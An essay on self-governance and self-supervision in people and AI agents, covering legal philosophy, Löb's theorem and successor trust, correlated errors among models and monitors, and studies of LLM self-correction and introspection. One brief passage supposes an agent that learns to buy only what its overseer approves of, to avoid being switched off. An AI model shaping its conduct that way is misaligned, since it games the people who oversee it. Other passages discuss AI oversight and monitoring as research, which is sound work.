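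In Hart's example of legal validity, a by-law of Oxfordshire County Council is valid because the council made it under a ministerial order. The order is valid because a statute gave the minister the power to make it, and the statute is valid because Parliament enacted it. The chain stops at the rule that what Parliament enacts is law. Hart called this kind of rule, by which a legal system identifies its laws, a rule of recognition.

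No higher rule makes the rule of recognition valid. It exists because judges and other officials use it to identify the law and criticise colleagues who don't. Hart thought it made no sense to call the rule valid or invalid. He compared it to the metre bar in Paris, which was then the ultimate test of whether anything was a metre long.

Hart's account is a counterexample to the claim that every authority needs a higher one. Parliament has authority over the council, but the rule of recognition needs no authority above it. The account also shows how lawmakers can bind themselves. A member of parliament who votes for a speed limit has to obey it when she drives home, because the rules give her only a share in the power to change the law, and she cannot exercise that power alone.

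It is less clear whether one person could have a rule of this kind. Other judges can point out when a judge misapplies the rule of recognition. If the gambler is the only judge of his vow, whatever he thinks complies with it will count as complying. He can compare his present judgment with his earlier ones, and on Sunday he can criticise what he did on Friday, but he also decides whether to accept that criticism.

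The comparison has another limit. Hart's rule explains what counts as law in any society, even a cruel one, but it does not show that anyone has a moral obligation to obey. Likewise, an agent whose conduct rested on a stable practice of its own would have an ultimate standard, but that standard might be a bad one.

### Answering to others without obeying them

In Andrea Westlund's account, other people have a role in self-governance but no authority over the agent. "Rethinking Relational Autonomy" (2009) argues that a self-governing person holds herself answerable for the commitments that guide her. Such a person is disposed to take others' requests for her reasons seriously and to respond to them.

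Westlund developed the idea by considering wives who defer to their husbands in everything. One wife can only report what her husband thinks, however a friend asks her why she defers. Another defers just as often but listens to the friend's objection and defends the way she lives. For Westlund, the second woman may govern herself and the first does not, although they make the same choices. The difference is the second woman's readiness to answer objections, which a woman living alone on an island could also have.

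Answerability differs from subordination because asking someone for a reason does not give a person the right to give them orders. A scientist should answer a colleague's objection with evidence or an argument, but the colleague can't make her withdraw her paper. A soldier, by contrast, may have to obey an officer who gives no reasons. Hobbes and Anscombe considered the power to command or release and did not discuss answerability.

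The gambler's sister can therefore ask why he went back to the casino, even though he promised her nothing. "I let myself off" would not satisfy her, because she wants to know why he let himself off. If he can't give a reason he would be willing to defend to her, he has some evidence that he went back because of the craving rather than by his own decision. Her question does not create an obligation, and he can refuse to answer it. But it can help with the weakness Kant described, the temptation to make an exception of oneself.

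Westlund's test is hard to apply from outside, because a well-coached cult member may answer every objection fluently without considering any of them. The test has to be whether an objection could change his mind, however well he replies.

Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, argues that machines cannot have the autonomy that moral responsibility requires. She draws on Stephen Darwall, who traces moral obligation to demands that people make on one another, and on Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means committing oneself to justifying it. In her view, machines process inputs and produce outputs without recognising anyone as an equal or making commitments.

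Her conclusion may be right about current systems, but the description of inputs and outputs fits a human brain too. A language model can give reasons when asked, and an objection can change its answer. It is more doubtful whether the answer commits the model to anything. If the next conversation begins with no record of the last one, nobody can hold the model to what it said.

### An agent with no principal

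*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, September 2026) defines autonomy entirely by who has authority. An agent is autonomous if no principal retains authority over its behavior. A principal has this authority through a mandate, a record of what the agent may do on the principal's behalf, which the principal can revoke. An agent with a mandate is called delegated. However well a driverless car drives, it is delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip.

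For Ferreira, an agent is autonomous even if its builder gave it its goals, provided the builder has kept no authority over how it pursues them. Ferreira's example is a program that learns a game by playing against itself. A thermostat whose owner has died is not autonomous, because Ferreira counts a system as an agent only if it has standing intentions, perceives its situation, appraises what matters, selects behavior within constraints and learns from feedback.

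Suppose a shipping company authorises an AI agent that meets all these conditions to buy fuel as cheaply as it can. At midnight the company ceases to exist, and the mandate ends with it. A liquidator now owns the computers but has given the agent no instructions. By Ferreira's definition, the agent was delegated before midnight and is autonomous afterwards. It keeps buying fuel with the same goal and the same way of judging prices, although the ships will never sail again. The end of the mandate removed the company's right to direct the agent without giving the agent any ability to question whether the fuel was worth buying.

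Ferreira could accept all of this, because the definition is meant to record a relation of authority, not how fully developed an agent is. A court can use it to establish that the liquidator is now responsible for the fuel purchases, since no principal is left to answer for them. The only mistake would be to read "autonomous" here as "self-governing".

The definition doesn't rule out a higher authority either. Ferreira separates a mandate from ownership and wants every agent, including an autonomous one, to have an identifiable owner who can shut it down. If the liquidator is entitled to switch the agent off whenever she dislikes a purchase, she can overrule it without giving it an instruction. An agent that understood this might learn to buy only what she approved of.

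A lawyer, by contrast, has a principal for much of her working day. Her client decides whether to settle and can dismiss her. She can still question his instructions, explain why she thinks they are unwise, and withdraw from the case if he asks her to lie, none of which the fuel-buying agent can do at 12:01.

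## How reliably a system can check itself

An agent can have its own standards and nobody above it, yet still be bad at finding its own mistakes. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931 limits self-checking only when the check is supposed to be a proof, though people often cite it as a reason to doubt that any system can check itself.

### What a theory cannot prove about itself

A formal theory is a set of axioms with rules for proving further statements. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. Gödel proved that a consistent theory cannot prove the statement that expresses its own consistency if a computer could list its axioms and it contains enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs by coding statements as numbers. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is an example of such a theory.

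Write Prov(P) for the arithmetical statement that T proves P, and P → Q for "if P, then Q". "Enough arithmetic" includes three conditions, for all statements P and Q:

1. If T proves P, then T proves Prov(P).
2. T proves that if Prov(P → Q) and Prov(P), then Prov(Q).
3. T proves that if Prov(P), then Prov(Prov(P)).

One might expect T to prove Prov(P) → P for every P, since this only says that whatever T proves is true. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that T proves it only when T also proves P itself. His proof uses a statement L that refers to itself. Within T, L is equivalent to Prov(L) → P. Suppose that T proves Prov(P) → P. Then:

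1. By the first two conditions and the meaning of L, T proves that if Prov(L) and Prov(Prov(L)), then Prov(P).
2. By the third condition, Prov(L) already implies Prov(Prov(L)), so T proves Prov(L) → Prov(P).
3. Together with the supposition, this gives Prov(L) → P, which is equivalent to L. So T proves L.
4. By the first condition, T then proves Prov(L), and by step 3 it proves P.

Gödel's theorem follows if P is the false statement 0 = 1. T is consistent exactly when it does not prove 0 = 1. Since T can refute 0 = 1, this amounts to Prov(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If T proved that, then by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore cannot prove its own consistency.

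Even if a theory could prove its own consistency, the proof would be no evidence that the theory is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that it is consistent.

### Trusting a successor

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff used Löb's theorem to raise a problem for agents that build improved versions of themselves. Suppose a robot acts only when it can prove in the theory T that the action is safe. It is considering building a faster robot that follows the same rule in the same theory. It can't work out in advance everything the faster robot will do, or there would be little point in building it. It knows only that the new robot will prove each action safe in T before taking it.

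To conclude that those actions will *be* safe, the first robot needs to prove, for every action, that if T proves the action safe then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that T can prove safe anyway, and the robot has not yet found those proofs. So it cannot give general approval to a successor that reasons exactly as it does. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle, where "tiling" agents are those that pass on their properties to their successors. The robot has the same difficulty approving the decisions it will make itself next week.

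One way around this problem is to build a successor that uses a weaker theory. If the first robot adds an axiom that T's proofs of safety are reliable, it can approve a successor that uses T without the axiom. But that successor can't approve another like itself. A robot that starts with ten such axioms, each stating that the theory below it is reliable, has none left after ten generations.

Another way is to use weaker arithmetic. The logician Dan Willard constructed theories that prove their own consistency. Gödel's theorem does not apply to them because they cannot prove that every two numbers have a product, but this is a serious handicap for a robot that does engineering. The robot also needs more than consistency, because a consistent theory can prove falsehoods. For example, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it remains so with the added false axiom that it is inconsistent.

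The most promising approach gives up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically, though he did not show that such agents would preserve their properties. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. It has a kind of self-trust: roughly, its current probability for a statement, conditional on its later giving that statement a probability above 90%, is at least about 90%. But this guarantee holds only in the long run and does not limit the errors at any particular time. *Understanding Trust* also sketches positive results for agents that maximise expected utility, using versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy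 that looked best before it received its evidence.

### Finding errors without proving there are none

These theorems still allow a system to find its own mistakes. A program can check a proof line by line, including one of its own. Peano arithmetic can even prove the consistency of any given finite set of its axioms, and every proof uses only finitely many. The ring of monitors that repaired one another's code did not have to prove anything about the whole ring. A robot can catch 99% of its own faults without violating any theorem, provided it doesn't claim to have proved its own reasoning sound.

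An outside checker doesn't remove the limit either. Mathematicians can prove in set theory that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but set theory makes stronger assumptions and cannot prove its own consistency. Someone who doubted Peano arithmetic would have at least as much reason to doubt set theory. In practice, people value an outside checker because it may fail in different cases from the system it checks, and whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

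### Errors that the checker shares

Suppose a system makes 1,000 errors in 100,000 cases, an error rate of 1%. A checker that misses 10% of them, regardless of their cause, leaves 100 errors, or 0.1%. If the checker also cannot detect half of the errors because it relies on the same false assumptions as the system, it misses those 500 plus 10% of the other 500, which leaves 550 errors, or 0.55%.

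More checking helps much less in the second case. A second independent checker would cut the 100 errors to 10. A second checker with the same blind spot as the first would cut the 550 only to 505, and no number of such checkers would get below 500. In general, if *e* is the original error rate, *b* the fraction of errors to which the checker is blind and *m* the fraction it misses among the rest, the remaining error rate is

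*e* × (*b* + (1 − *b*)*m*).

When *b* is large, making *m* smaller achieves very little.

Engineers once hoped to keep *b* close to zero by having several teams write the same program separately. The system runs all the versions and uses the output that most of them agree on. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates this proposal to 1978 and describes new interest in it now that language models have made extra versions cheap to produce.

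Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at a university in Virginia and another in California wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

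Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 of the million cases, two or more programs failed together. The paper's figures imply that this would have happened on only about 126 cases if the programs had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 cases, and one of the California programs failed on all of them too. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together.

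Some of the shared faults were easy to understand afterwards. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Nobody had copied anyone else. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest, so it seems that hard parts of a task can lead different people to the same mistake.

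The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless. Their count may also overstate the danger, because it includes cases where two programs gave different wrong answers, and comparing those answers would at least have revealed an error. Advocates of the method objected to the experiment, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of describing it inaccurately.

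For the most critical systems, it would be hard to test whether failures are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates these systems need. A billion hours of operation, for instance, is more than 100,000 years.

Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer on questions that both get wrong. With three wrong options, random errors would match a third of the time. The correlation was substantially higher for accurate models, and for models with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that errors become more similar as models improve. Similarity rose only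 slightly with question difficulty, so the trend probably has little to do with better models failing only on hard questions, where some wrong answer is especially tempting.

Developers who ask several models to judge an output, and accept it if enough of them agree, are assuming that the models' errors are independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that shared errors can change the conclusions of such evaluations, and proposes giving less weight to agreement among judges whose errors are correlated. A model that reviews its own work is close to the extreme case of correlated errors, since the reviewer and the author have the same training.

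### Language models correcting their own mistakes

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that the models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right and then reviews all its answers. If it corrects 5 wrong answers but changes 8 right ones to wrong ones, its score falls to 77.

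When a model fails to correct an error, it may not know any better, or it may not be using what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one condition, Tsui wrote the error into the beginning of the model's own reply, such as "The answer is 3" after a question about 1 + 1, and let the model continue. In the other, the error was in the user's message. He defined the blind spot as

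1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

On the simplest questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was the user's but only 42.7% of the time when the error was in its own reply, a blind spot of 57%.

The average blind spot for 14 open-source models was 64.5%. None was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Tsui also tried adding "Wait" after the error in the model's reply. The table shows how often the models reached the right answer.

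| Type of problem | Error in user's message | Error in model's reply | Error in model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions about numbers and letters | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics with an inserted mistake | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics with mistakes that models really made | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

A single word cannot have taught the models arithmetic, so they must already have had much of the ability they were failing to use. Tsui traces the failure to training data. The typical example answer in the usual collections contains no phrase like "wait" or "hold on", because people prefer polished answers to ones that include mistakes and corrections. Further training on only 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections reduced one model's blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models, whose training data contain many corrections, had a small blind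 spot, and some corrected errors in their own replies slightly more often than errors in the user's messages.

The 64.5% figure is based on errors that Tsui inserted, not errors the models made themselves. In the user's-error condition, the models also started a fresh reply, which may help regardless of whose error it is. Tsui therefore limits his claims to a model's role in the conversation. He also tested a few small models on errors they had made themselves and left uncorrected. Presenting these errors as the user's was usually not enough for the models to correct them, and they reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. If a second copy of a system corrected 10% of its errors, a 1% error rate would fall only to 0.9%.

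Several studies investigate where self-correction fails. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) examines four families of small open-weight models and finds that they fail to correct themselves mainly because they don't detect errors while reasoning. When the researchers inserted an outside statement of low confidence, the models abandoned mistaken lines of reasoning. But they solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when they had the error's location, which suggests that better monitoring would not be enough. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) also attributes much of the problem to poor error detection. It has models reason in separate steps, so that a model can find the faulty step and try again from the last correct one. This improved self-correction, particularly in larger models.

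Training can also improve detection. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), small models that practised verifying their own solutions became much more accurate at it, and better at assessing other models' solutions.

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes corrections that follow an obvious problem, such as a contradiction, from those in which a model rechecks a step although nothing has visibly gone wrong. The second kind was common in reasoning models and largely absent in the others. A model that rechecks its work only after a contradiction has the same weakness as the brain's conflict monitor, which cannot detect a confident mistake.

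A more capable model can correct a smaller share of its errors and still end up with fewer of them. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that two weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one, and suggests that stronger models make "deeper" errors. If a weak model makes 40 errors and fixes 20, while a strong one makes 10 and fixes 3, the strong model corrects 30% of its errors rather than 50%, but has 7 left rather than 20. The models in this comparison are old, and the newer studies of self-correction mostly used small open-weight models, so this research is better evidence of what limits self-correction than of how often the leading models of 2026 miss their own mistakes.

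### Language models reporting on their own states

A model might also check itself by monitoring its internal states. Asking it about those states is a weak test of whether it can, because it can imitate the many descriptions of human thoughts in its training text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore changed the internal states of Anthropic's Claude models and tested whether their reports changed accordingly.

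A model's activations are the numbers its network computes as it processes text. Lindsey recorded them while a model read "Tell me about" followed by a word such as "dust", then subtracted the average activations for other words. The difference represents the concept of dust. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added this difference to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it detected anything. To succeed, the model had to report an injection before mentioning the word, and then name the concept correctly. If it had mentioned the word first, it could have inferred the injection from its own text.

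Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best settings, and the released models never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Injecting the same concepts did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree cannot explain the result.

If half of 100 trials contained an injection, a model with these rates would report 10 of them and miss 40, so 40 of its 90 "no" answers would be wrong. Its "yes" answers would be reliable in this test, but they might not be outside the laboratory. Seeing no false alarms in 100 trials is quite compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 1%. If someone tampered with one conversation in 1,000, that rate would produce about 50 false alarms for each real detection. The models also did much worse without a hint. When Lindsey injected a concept and asked only whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything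 unusual, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the injection.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to ordinary self-checking. He put an irrelevant word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write that. Normally it called the word an accident. But if he also injected the concept of bread into its activations before the word appeared, it often accepted the word as intentional. The model was apparently comparing the reply with some trace of its earlier state. This is a sensible way to check, but someone who can alter the trace can make the check pass.

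Other researchers have since reproduced the basic finding in models that anyone can download. *Latent Introspection* (2026) replicates it in a Qwen model, and *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) does so in Qwen and Llama models using 821 concepts. In the second study, the models often detected an injection correctly but guessed the wrong concept, disproportionately "apple".

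*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) offers an explanation, based mainly on Google's Gemma 3. One group of features responds to many kinds of disturbance and suppresses another group that would otherwise produce the answer "no". Naming the concept depends on largely separate processes in later layers, so the model can detect a disturbance without identifying it.

The same study finds that models do not acquire this ability by learning to predict text. A version of Gemma trained only to predict text reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. The ability appeared when developers trained models on pairs of better and worse answers. Training models to refuse some requests seems to hide it. When the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusal, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.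 A low detection rate may therefore partly reflect training that discourages a model from reporting what it detects.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that this is introspection. In Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" were always true together, so the results don't show which one a model detects. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept and nobody altered its activations. Four open-weight models frequently reported these as injections, even when explicitly instructed to distinguish the two. In their view, real introspection requires a representation of the model's own state, and a mechanism that responds whenever activity crosses some threshold would not have one.

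Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input text did as well or better. When they derived labels unrelated to the text's meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label. The original successes therefore don't show that the models had any special access to their own internal states.

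I think this objection matters less for catching errors than for the philosophy of mind, since a smoke detector is useful even though it has no representation of itself. But the models' confusion is also a practical weakness, because the right response depends on the cause. If a user has written something strange, the model should probably just answer carefully, but if someone has altered its activations, it should distrust its own judgment.

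A model can also report only some of its processing. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for patterns of activation that make the model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. These patterns accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation in the model's representation of a typical concept, but its reports of what it was thinking of depended almost entirely on them. The researchers asked the model to think of a sport, for example, and then replaced the reportable part of its representation with that of another sport. The new sport became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they replaced the other 93% or so of the representation.

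Part of this result was to be expected, since Gurnee and colleagues chose the patterns for their effect on words. The more informative finding is that the rest of the representation had no effect on the answer when they stopped it from influencing the reportable part. Information outside that part can still guide what the model does. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage written in the past tense, it used the right tense, but "past" did not appear among the reportable patterns until someone asked about the tense directly.

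The same technique lets people look for signals that a model has not put into words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), an introduction to the work for general readers, gives examples in which the patterns indicated that a model had recognised a bug in code, or that search results contained hidden instructions meant to hijack it. An outside monitor could use such signals even if the model's reply never mentioned them, but the method can easily miss ideas that the model has no single word for.

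## Whether self-governance requires self-supervision

A system that catches only some of its own errors might still govern itself, and perhaps self-governance doesn't require self-checking at all. The argument that it does is short:

1. To govern conduct is to hold it to a standard.
2. Holding conduct to a standard takes detecting departures from it and correcting them.
3. In self-governance, the agent does the governing.
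4. A self-governing agent must therefore detect and correct its own departures, which is self-supervision.

Something can conform to a standard without being held to it. A steam engine with an even fire and a constant load would run steadily at the mill owner's target speed without a governor, but nothing would keep it there, and it would slow down if someone connected another loom. Likewise, a man who has never had the chance to take a bribe has conformed to the rule against bribery, but that is little evidence that he governs himself by it.

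Garnett would reject the first premise. On his account, an agent is self-ruled if no other agent rules her, so a drifter who does whatever occurs to him could qualify without holding himself to anything. Something like the premise holds on most other accounts, because they require an agent's motives to fit her own point of view or the reasons she has.

Even for people who accept every premise, the conclusion could mean any of the following:

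- The agent supervises each of her acts as she performs it.
- She is able to supervise herself, and does so when something calls for it.
- She is able to supervise herself, and this ability extends to the way she does the supervising.

Theorists disagree over a similar question about autonomy in general. Buss and Westlund note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that some require an agent to meet the conditions for autonomy whenever she makes up her mind, while others require only that she *would* meet them in certain circumstances.

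### Acting without checking

A simultaneous interpreter who stopped to ask whether each word was right would soon fall behind the speaker. Most of what people do is similarly unreflective, as Kornblith (2019) points out in *Don't Think Twice, It's Alright*. It would be strange if people governed themselves only when they reflected on what they were doing.

An agent also cannot meet a duty to supervise all its acts if supervising is itself an act, because every check would need its own check. The interpreter would have to keep checking her checks on the first word and would never reach the second.

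Monitoring is probably automatic in many skills, and since the agent doesn't *perform* it, no regress begins. The interpreter's brain, for example, may detect a slip of the tongue while she attends to the speaker. But a monitor for slips of the tongue will not detect that she has begun to soften a minister's insults because she likes him. If she notices that at all, she will probably do so by thinking about what she is doing, and she cannot do that continuously while she interprets.

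Philosophers of knowledge have had the same dispute about belief. Laurence BonJour held that a belief is justified only if the believer has critically reflected on it, and Kornblith objected that this would leave people with hardly any justified beliefs. Smithies's *Reflection On* develops William Alston's alternative, that a justified belief is one that *could* survive critical reflection, whether or not anyone has tested it. The corresponding claim about conduct is that a self-governing agent must be able to check herself but need not always do so.

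### Being able to check when it matters

An agent's ability to check herself does little good unless something prompts her to use it. Kornblith illustrates ordinary reflection with a coffee drinker who has a cup at home, finishes a pot at the office before lunch, has more with lunch, and then makes another pot. The habit has grown slowly without his fully realising it. He could have reviewed it at any time, but nothing prompted him to. The requirement should therefore be that an agent can check herself and tends to do so when something is going wrong.

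Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, discusses Huckleberry Finn, who checks his own conduct and is better for ignoring the result. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Like everyone around him, he believes this amounts to stealing from Miss Watson, who owns Jim. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, finds none, and resolves to turn him in, but when the opportunity comes, he can't. He calls himself weak-willed and decides he may as well remain a bad boy.

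Arpaly calls this inverse akrasia. Akrasia is acting against one's better judgment, and it is inverse when the act is right because the judgment was mistaken. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought Huck was merely squeamish, in which case he did something good by accident. Arpaly prefers a reading on which Huck, during his days on the raft, comes to see that Jim is a person like himself, without ever thinking it through. They share a language, much of their knowledge and the same superstitions, and at one point Huck surprises himself by apologising to Jim. If this perception makes him reluctant, he acts for the reason that makes his act right, and he deserves praise even though he thinks he is doing wrong.

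Clarke (2020) argues in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* that a careful reading of the novel, especially its final part, supports neither Bennett's lesson nor Arpaly's. Even if Clarke is right about Twain's Huck, a boy like the one Arpaly describes could exist, and the argument can be about him.

Huck's self-supervision begins as it does in the argument for the requirement. He detects a departure from his standard and tries to correct it. If he governs himself when he protects Jim, he does so despite his self-supervision.

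But Arpaly argues that Huck is praiseworthy, and one can accept that without saying that he governed himself. In another of her examples, Ron, an extremist, wants very much to kill Tamara. He believes that killing fellow Jews is wrong but that killing people in general is not, and he leaves Tamara alone because she is Jewish. Ron detects a murderous wish, tests it against his principle and overrules it, which is thorough self-supervision. Arpaly gives him no moral credit, because Tamara's ethnicity has nothing to do with why it would be wrong to kill her, but one can still say that he governed himself.

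Killmister, in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, offers a way to be more exact about Huck. Killmister divides autonomy into three dimensions:

- whether the agent regards the attitudes that move her as reasonable
- whether her intentions follow what she takes herself to have reason to do
- whether her actions follow her intentions

Huck does well only on the second of these, since he resolved to do what he thought he had most reason to do. He saw his reluctance as a weakness, and he did not carry out his resolution.

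He may have been acting on a principle, however. *Can there be 'unprincipled virtue'?* (2007), a reply to Arpaly's later book, objects that she confuses responding to reasons unknowingly with holding a principle in an incomplete and provisional way. The second description could fit Huck, who believes in loyalty to friends but thinks property rights outweigh it. By protecting Jim, he would then be following one of his principles while breaking another that he had wrongly ranked above it.

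On any of these readings, Huck can notice when he falls short of a standard, so he is not an example of self-governance without that ability. We need someone who lacks it, such as an imaginary ferryman who treats his passengers fairly because he sees them as people with somewhere to go, but who cannot recognise unfairness in his own conduct. One day a deaf woman doesn't answer his greeting. He takes her silence for contempt and leaves her on the bank. He never sees anything wrong with this, and he will do the same next time.

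Defenders of the requirement say that an agent like this keeps to his standards only by luck. Kornblith rejects the parallel view about belief, which he describes as the thought that if I never reflect, I am "just crossing my fingers and hoping for the best".

The reply is too quick as it stands. Young children and animals cannot reflect on their beliefs, but Kornblith points out that reliable mental processes produce many of those beliefs, so it is no coincidence that many of them are true. The ferryman's fairness is no coincidence either, and unlike Kant's self-interested shopkeeper, he responds to what makes fairness right. Arpaly argues that the shopkeeper would be doing right by accident even if the pursuit of profit always led to honest prices, because his reason has nothing to do with what makes honesty right.

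The ferryman is also fortunate that his circumstances rarely mislead him. He stays fair until a passenger cannot hear him, much as an engine without a governor keeps its speed until someone adds a loom. An agent who can reliably notice her failures will keep to her standards in a wider range of circumstances. But this is a difference of degree, so it supports the claim that self-supervision improves self-governance much more strongly than the claim that self-governance requires it.

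Smithies suggests a difference in kind. Holding someone responsible means treating him as an appropriate target of praise, blame or resentment, which are ways of demanding that he meet a standard. It is pointless to demand this of a creature that cannot understand the demand and apply it to what it does. When a dog destroys the flowers in Kornblith's garden, Kornblith holds the neighbour responsible, not the dog. The ferry company could likewise train the ferryman or replace him, but reproaching him would achieve nothing.

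Responsibility and self-governance are different. Buss and Westlund allow that someone who cannot tell right from wrong might govern herself without being to blame for what she does. Such a person could still correct herself by other standards, such as prudence. The ferryman has no standard of fairness that he could notice himself breaking. An observer can infer one from his conduct, just as one can infer a bacterium's "goal" of reaching the light, but it is odd to say that the ferryman holds himself to it. This is the best reason to count the ability to notice and correct one's failures as a condition of self-governance, and it does not depend on how often the ability succeeds.

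### Whether the checking must cover itself

In *On Reflection* (2012), Kornblith argued that reflection has the same weaknesses as whatever it examines. If a belief needs reflection to be respectable, so does the belief that the reflection produces. "No amount of reflective scrutiny is enough," he wrote, because whenever a person stops reflecting, she relies on something she has not examined.

He also had evidence that reflection often goes wrong. In a study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), which Smithies describes, people chose between identical pairs of socks. They strongly favoured the pairs on the right without realising it, and explained their choices by differences in texture and colour that didn't exist. Kornblith concluded that asking people to think harder about where their beliefs come from is useless in many such cases, and that what feels like screening one's beliefs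 is often "little more than self-congratulation".

If self-governance required an agent to supervise her own supervising at every level, Kornblith's regress would show that nobody governs herself. If it required reliable self-supervision, many people would govern themselves less than they think.

Smithies answers the regress about belief by appealing to what an idealised thinker would believe. On his account, my belief that it is raining is justified if an idealised version of me, with the same evidence and unlimited time to reflect, would still hold it. Children and animals can therefore have justified beliefs without doing the reflecting themselves. This answer does not extend to self-governance, because a toddler whose idealised self could have reviewed her conduct still does not govern herself. Smithies does not claim otherwise, and he holds that responsibility requires an ability the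 person actually has.

His reply to the evidence is more useful here. Some experiments favour reflection. In one, people were better at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs from one peg to another, when they had to state a reason for each move. In another, deliberation counteracted people's tendency to favour one identifiable victim when giving to charity. In the sock study, careful reflection could not have revealed the bias towards the right, but a participant could have realised by reflecting that she had no reason to think the right-hand pair was better, and then tossed a coin.

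After reading about the experiment, she can also shuffle the pairs before choosing, keep a record of her choices, or ask a friend to watch her. People can find faults in how they examine themselves the same way they find faults in anything else, without having to look inward. Asking a friend to watch her does not mean that the friend governs her, and neither would having to answer for her choices.

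Defenders of reflection can add that it is often a way of deciding rather than an attempt to observe one's own mind. When the shopper asks which pair to buy, she isn't trying to discover a choice she has already made. This makes the sock study less important, but reflection of this kind doesn't always change what a person does. In Killmister's example, Sally is afraid of flying. She knows that planes are much safer than cars and believes her fear is irrational, but she still drives to her holidays.

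A finite agent can therefore meet only a modest version of the requirement, that no part of how she checks herself is permanently closed to correction. Accounts of self-governance differ on whether it requires even this. Suppose a clerk reviews each day against a list of faults that his father drew up, including lateness, waste and vanity. He catches most of his lapses and makes amends, but he cannot question the list or notice that he always excuses his vanity. Frankfurt could say the clerk governs himself if he wants to live by the list, and Watson could say so if he believes it describes a good life. Mele would say the clerk doesn't govern himself, because he cannot critically examine the motives he lives by. In Evanston's terms, the clerk governs *from* the self without governing the self.

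### A server that repairs itself

Self-supervision is not sufficient for self-governance. Suppose a clinic's server runs for months without attention. Its monitors restart crashed programs, restore damaged files and check one another, so the server also supervises its own monitoring. But it deletes patients' records after ten years because the clinic's owner wrote that policy.

The owner changes the retention period from ten years to ten days. The server deletes hundreds of thousands of records that are now too old. When a nurse restores one, the server classifies it as a fault and deletes it again. The self-supervision works perfectly, but each correction brings the server's conduct closer to a standard set by its owner.

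Protecting the policy from the owner wouldn't help. If the monitors treated her edit as tampering and reversed it, they would be enforcing her old instruction against her new one. Letting the server rewrite the policy would give it what Boden calls reflective modification, but this would help only if the server had some basis for the rewrite other than a further instruction.

The server cannot find fault with the policy itself. A records manager who received the same order might think of patients who would need their histories, and ask why the owner wanted the change. The manager might also carry out the order because she agreed with it.

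### Five cases compared

The table applies the four notions to a thermostat, the server, a bacterium, an agent built on a language model, and an adult human. "Disputed" marks the entries where the accounts disagree.

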